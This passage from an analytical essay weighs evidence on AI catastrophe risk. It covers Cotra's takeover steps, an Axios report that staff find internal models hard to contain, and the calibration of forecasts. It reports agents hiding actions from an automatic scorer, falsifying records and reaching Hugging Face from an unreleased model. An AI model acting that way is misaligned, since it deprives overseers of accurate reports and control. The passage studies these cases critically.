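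"More than 50% of the way" is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale. Agents that cooperate in large numbers may be halfway there on cooperation while the chance of a takeover remains small. If the first of the four steps had a 60% chance of happening, and each later step had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be about 13%. Cotra did not give such figures, and the later steps depend as much on what companies and governments do as on what agents can do.

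Cotra also warned that the next case may be less obvious. These agents hid their actions mainly from an automatic scorer, but could have tried to fool human investigators if that had been their goal. The worry is reasonable because some of them did falsify parts of their records. But it makes the theory harder to test, because if dangerous agents are expected to hide well, a year with no detected incidents is consistent with both safety and danger. Only a search thorough enough to find hidden agents could distinguish the two.

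### Doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

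Neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Such testimony is useful mainly because these employees may have seen the unreleased models fail, while the MIT survey's participants mostly had to judge from public models and papers. But readers can't question anonymous sources or find out whether they ran the tests themselves or heard about them from others. "Many" could mean 30 people or 1,000. Employees who are satisfied also have less reason to contact a journalist.

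AI companies and their employees have reasons both to play down risks and to exaggerate them, so their motives alone don't show whether to believe them. A company that wants to sell a model has reason to play down its dangers. But it may also benefit from a reputation for having something too powerful to release, which can impress investors and customers, and strict safety rules may be easier for a rich company to meet than for a new competitor. Employees who own shares could lose money if releases stop, which makes their warnings more credible, but a safety team may want a larger budget. It is more useful to ask what a statement commits the speaker to. A company would face consequences for breaking a promise to hold back a named model until it passes a published test, but not for saying that it "may" slow down and then carrying on.

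If the Axios account is accurate, tests revealed the problems before release and staff know about them, which partly counts against the claim that such risks come as a surprise. The danger then comes from what the companies do next, including how they use the models internally. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face while running on a model the company never meant to sell, so deciding not to release a model is only a partial safeguard.

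### Judging forecasts of events that have not happened

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against hundreds of outcomes, as they can with a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain. Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% and another at 1%. If none happens by then, the first group gave that result a 79% chance and the second gave it 99%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the second by only 56% to 44%.

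Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than many experts had predicted. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate as settled, though it does not prove that they underestimated AI's dangers, which also depend on safeguards and institutions.

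Expert opinion also partly reflects the evidence in earlier sections. If a participant rated misaligned AI as dangerous because of experiments in which models learned to cheat, counting both the experiments and the rating as evidence would count the same result twice.

Judgement is more useful on questions where nobody can run the experiment, such as whether a government would switch off a model that its hospitals depend on. People who have worked in ministries or hospitals know things about that question that no test of a model will reveal. Insiders can also tell outsiders where to look for evidence. For example, the Axios account gives regulators a reason to ask both companies for the records of their internal containment tests, and those records would be much stronger evidence than the account itself.

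Surveys could become more useful if they included questions whose answers will be known soon. Researchers could ask the same experts how many incidents involving AI agents will come to light next year, and how many of those will have gone unnoticed for more than a month. After a few years, readers would at least know whose short-term forecasts were accurate.
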